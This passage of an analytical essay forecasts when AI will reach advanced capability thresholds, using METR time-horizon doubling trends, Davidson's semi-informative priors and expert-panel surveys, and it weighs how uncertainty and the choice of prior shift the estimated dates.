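The table starts from 40 hours, a working week, for GPT-6 Astra. The doubling time ranges from 3.6 months, the latest figure Faisal cites, to 7 months, the rate since 2019 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The threshold ranges from a working month (167 hours) to ten working years (20,000 hours). The correction is a factor of 100, because Naam estimates that the original AI 2027 scenario overstates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

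| Threshold | Doublings needed | Wait on the benchmark | Wait with a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 2.1 | 0.6 to 1.2 years | 2.6 to 5.1 years |
| Working year | 5.6 | 1.7 to 3.3 years | 3.7 to 7.2 years |
| Ten working years | 9.0 | 2.7 to 5.2 years | 4.7 to 9.1 years |

Counting from September 2026, the benchmark dates run from spring 2027 to late 2031. With a hundredfold gap, they run from spring 2029 to autumn 2035.

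These ranges run from the case where every input takes its most favourable value to the case where every input takes its least favourable, and both cases are unlikely. Suppose instead that the threshold, the gap (from none to hundredfold) and the doubling time vary independently, with all values in each range equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The median wait is then 3.6 years, and the 80% range is 2.0 to 5.7 years, or roughly autumn 2028 to spring 2032.

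This range of less than four years looks suspiciously narrow, because the threshold and the gap are both guesses. Farmer and Lafond's formula gave an 80% range of 27 years for the date when solar power would undercut a competitor, even with 33 years of data on the quantity being forecast.

The range is so narrow because the formula uses the logarithm of the threshold. The highest threshold in the table is 120 times the lowest, but that is only 6.9 doublings, or about two years at the faster rate. Lewis notes that the AI Futures Project extrapolates the 80% time horizon even further, to somewhere between 3 and 125 years. Raising the table's highest threshold from ten working years to 125 adds another 13 months at the faster rate. According to the essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, METR once suggested that a horizon of tens of hours might be enough to automate much of AI research. AI has now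 reached horizons of that length.

Errors in the starting value shrink in the same way. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." At the faster rate, the date could come about nine months earlier or four months later if the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is wrong by the same factors.

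Nearby thresholds give firmer dates. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners reconsider their longer timelines once AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own. Two working weeks is one doubling away, so AI should reach that length on METR's tasks between January and April 2027. Even if the doubling time is 14 months, the date is still before the end of 2027.

### What the range leaves out

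The calculation allows for a lot of uncertainty about levels but very little about anything else. Its doubling time ranges only from 3.6 to 7 months, although OpenAI's success rates on its own work gave 19 months at the 80% level. That estimate is very uncertain, but with it and the same thresholds and gap, the wait could be anywhere from 3 to 25 years. Growth could also speed up again. If it became 1.9 times as fast, as METR found Anthropic's index did after October 2025, the wait would be between 4 months and 2.5 years.

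Lewis thinks people are too quick to treat every objection to the time horizon as a fixed offset. They grant that METR's tasks are tidy and that a 50% success rate is low, multiply by some factor, and find that this barely changes the date on an exponential trend. That works if the factor is constant, but not if it grows or the trend stops being exponential.

*METR Time Horizons* argues that at least one of three things must be true: AI could reach the top of METR's and Epoch AI's benchmarks without becoming artificial general intelligence (AGI), the recent pace is temporary, or AGI is coming in the late 2020s. In the first case, the link between the benchmarks and AGI fails. In the second, the slope of the trend changes. The post predicted a slowdown, but its median forecast was still only about three years to AGI.

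These two positions are compatible because a slowdown doesn't cancel earlier gains. If the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months for two years, it ends up about ten times as long as if it had doubled every 7 months. Even if growth then returns to the old rate, AI stays about two years ahead of the old trend.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* compares METR's method to using Stone Age canoeing records to forecast a moon landing. Canoes were bound to come before spaceships, but knowing when the first canoe was built does little to help predict when the first rocket would be. The essay also questions whether time is a good unit of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard.

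A commenter replied that METR had found an empirical regularity, like the scaling laws, and that such a trend can be useful without a theory of why it holds. The essay's author answered that the scaling laws have more evidence behind them, and that even their implications for timelines are unclear. The commenter's point is a good reason to expect longer time horizons next year. It doesn't do much to answer the canoe objection, because continued improvement in boats is already a premise of that objection.

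Suppose there is a 20% chance that the trend never leads to the event, either because growth levels off or because METR measures the wrong ability. The median wait then rises only from 3.6 to 4.1 years, but the upper end of the 80% range goes from 5.7 years to never. A forecaster who publishes only the median hides nearly all of this change. The 20% is a judgement, and another forecaster could defend 5% or 50%.

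### Forecasting without a trend

Someone who distrusts the link completely could ignore the measurements and ask how often people succeed at projects like building AGI. This approach needs neither extrapolation nor reasoning from first principles, the two methods Erdil contrasts. Tom Davidson developed it at Open Philanthropy in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

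Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for the chance that something will happen on the next attempt when every earlier attempt has failed. After n failures, the chance is 1/(n + 2), so before the first attempt it is one half. If each year of research counts as one attempt, the rule would have given even odds of AGI in the first year of the field, which is absurd.

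Davidson replaced the one half with a first-year probability, f, which the forecaster has to choose. After n years without success, the formulas are:

chance of success next year = 1 / (1/f + n)

chance of success within k years = k / (1/f + n + k − 1)

To choose f, he looked at how often people had achieved other ambitious research goals, how rarely a technology transforms society, and how long notable mathematical conjectures had stayed open. He considered values between 1/1,000 and 1/50 reasonable and used 1/300 as his central estimate.

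AI research is usually dated from a workshop in 1956, so by the end of 2026 it will have gone 70 years without AGI. With f at 1/300, the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/370, or 0.27%. The chance by the end of 2036 is 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1), or 2.6%. That second chance rises to 7.8% with the highest value of f and falls to 0.9% with the lowest.

The 70 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. The starting date also matters little. If the serious attempt began in 2012, when deep learning took off, the chance by the end of 2036 is 3.1%.

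The priors are semi-informative because they are based on facts about research in general but not on how close AI is. The formula gives the same answer whether the best AI can barely write a sentence or can do a week of a programmer's work. Davidson intended it as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence. He also tried counting attempts by the amount of research or compute instead of by calendar time, and his overall estimate for 2036 was about 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

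### Flat over years or flat over compute

Davidson's results changed with the way he counted attempts. Forecasters face the same problem whenever they represent ignorance by treating all possibilities as equally likely, because they have to specify the possibilities.

Suppose we are sure that advanced AI will arrive within 30 years of the end of 2026. Suppose also that effective compute grows tenfold every year for the first ten years, then tenfold every two years for the remaining 20, so it grows by 20 factors of ten in all. Three forecasters each claim to know nothing more, and each spreads the probability evenly over a different quantity.

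| Spread evenly over | Chance by end of 2036 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 33% | end of 2041 |
| Factors of ten of compute | 50% | end of 2036 |
| Amount of compute | practically zero | mid-2056 |

The third forecaster expects AI almost at the end because nearly all of the compute in the range comes from the last few years of growth. The first two forecasters differ because growth is fastest at the beginning. If compute grew at a constant rate, each year would add the same number of factors of ten, and the two would agree.

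Spreading the probability over factors of ten seems the most reasonable of the three for a quantity whose size we hardly know. Scaling laws give this some support, because the reducible part of the loss falls fairly regularly with each multiplication of compute. But these are reasons to think that compute matters in a particular way, so this forecaster is no longer reasoning from ignorance alone.

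### The expert panel and the AI Futures Project

Published forecasts differ even more than these three. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts when AGI would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the experts gave a median chance of 80% that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so their unconditional median would be later than 2050.

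At almost the same time, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder had moved to mid-2028. The two dates are about 22 years apart, but they refer to very different events.

An automated coder only has to be worth more to an AI company than all its human software engineers, even if it isn't better than them at every part of the job. The panel's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AI reached that level in nearly all of these occupations by 2032 but not until 2050 in psychotherapy, the panel's date would be 2050.

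Differences in definition can easily be this large, as the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey of AI researchers showed. Sarma and colleagues add that asking about the same event in a different way can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

We could tell how much of the 22 years comes from differences in belief instead only if both groups dated both events. Suppose the panel expected an automated coder in 2035. The groups would then differ by 7 years on that event, and the other 15 would be the time the panel expects between an automated coder and AGI. If Kokotajlo also expected AGI, as the panel defines it, in 2031, the groups would differ by 19 years on AGI. They would then disagree mostly about what happens after AI takes over coding, in particular how much it would speed up the rest of AI research, and better measurements of coding ability can't settle that.

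### Does ignorance favour late dates?

If nobody knows what the benchmarks measure, one natural conclusion is that advanced AI is probably a long way off. Most ambitious technologies take decades, and Davidson's formula gives only a 2.6% chance of advanced AI in the next ten years. On this view, the burden of proof is on anyone who predicts it by 2030.

Ignorance makes a forecast less certain in both directions. Suppose a forecaster's median is ten years from now, and the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. If a typical error is a factor of 2, there is a 4% chance that AI arrives within 3 years and a 6% chance that it takes more than 30. If a typical error is a factor of 5, the chances are 23% and 25%. The average wait also rises from 13 years to 37, because a few very late dates pull it up. But a government deciding whether to prepare for AI within three years should take that possibility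 much more seriously with the larger error.

The reply assumes that the median stays where it was. With the median fixed, doubts about the measure should make someone who expects AI soon less confident that it is near, and someone who expects it much later less confident that it is far away. Take one person with a median 3.6 years away, as in the earlier calculation, and another with a median of 24 years, close to the expert panel's 2050. If a typical error is a factor of 1.5, the first person gives AI a 99% chance of arriving within ten years and the second gives it 2%. If a typical error is a factor of 5, the chances are 74% and 29%.

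Ignorance can also move the median date if a forecaster responds to it by dropping the trend and falling back on a prior. The median then depends on which prior they choose. Davidson's formula gives late dates, while a prior that spreads probability evenly over factors of ten of compute gives much earlier ones. The claim that ignorance favours late dates assumes that calendar years are the right unit to count, and that assumption needs its own argument.

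Few people are completely sure that the trend is worthless, and even a little trust in it raises the forecast considerably. In the earlier calculation, the event always happens within ten years. Someone who gives that calculation a 10% chance of being right and otherwise relies on Davidson's formula should put the chance of the event by the end of 2036 at about 12%, nearly five times what the formula gives alone. If they give the two equal weight, the chance is 51%. These figures assume that both refer to the same event, but an AI that can do ten-year software projects might still fall short of Davidson's AGI.

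*The “Length” of “Horizons”* accepts that simple abilities usually come before transformative ones, so an AI that can't work a mouse cursor probably can't improve itself either. Such failures were good evidence that advanced AI was not imminent, and they have become rarer. When they disappear, we lose a reason to expect a long wait, but we still don't know how long the wait will be.

People close to the work are uncertain too. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. One pretraining researcher there thinks they are still better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but isn't at all sure this will last long.
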